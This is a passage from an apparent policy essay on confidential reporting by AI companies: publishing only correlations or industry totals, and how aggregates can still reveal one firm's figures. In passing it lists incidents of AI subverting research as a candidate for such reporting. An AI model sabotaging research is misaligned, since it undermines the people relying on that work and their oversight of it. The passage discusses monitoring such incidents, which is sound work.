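A validation study doesn't have to publish all the data it uses. An auditor could see the effects of each release at several companies and publish only the correlation and its uncertainty interval. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They consider incidents in which AI subverts research, and the way companies divide their compute, promising candidates for such reporting. The software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* let outside researchers use anonymised internal data, though its engineering records were probably less sensitive than an AI developer's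 training methods.

Percentages and totals can still reveal more than a company intends. OpenAI published only relative changes in its August computing, but readers can calculate from them that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of it. If only two companies report to a government, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Adding companies makes it harder to work out any one company's figure, as long as they don't share their figures with one another.
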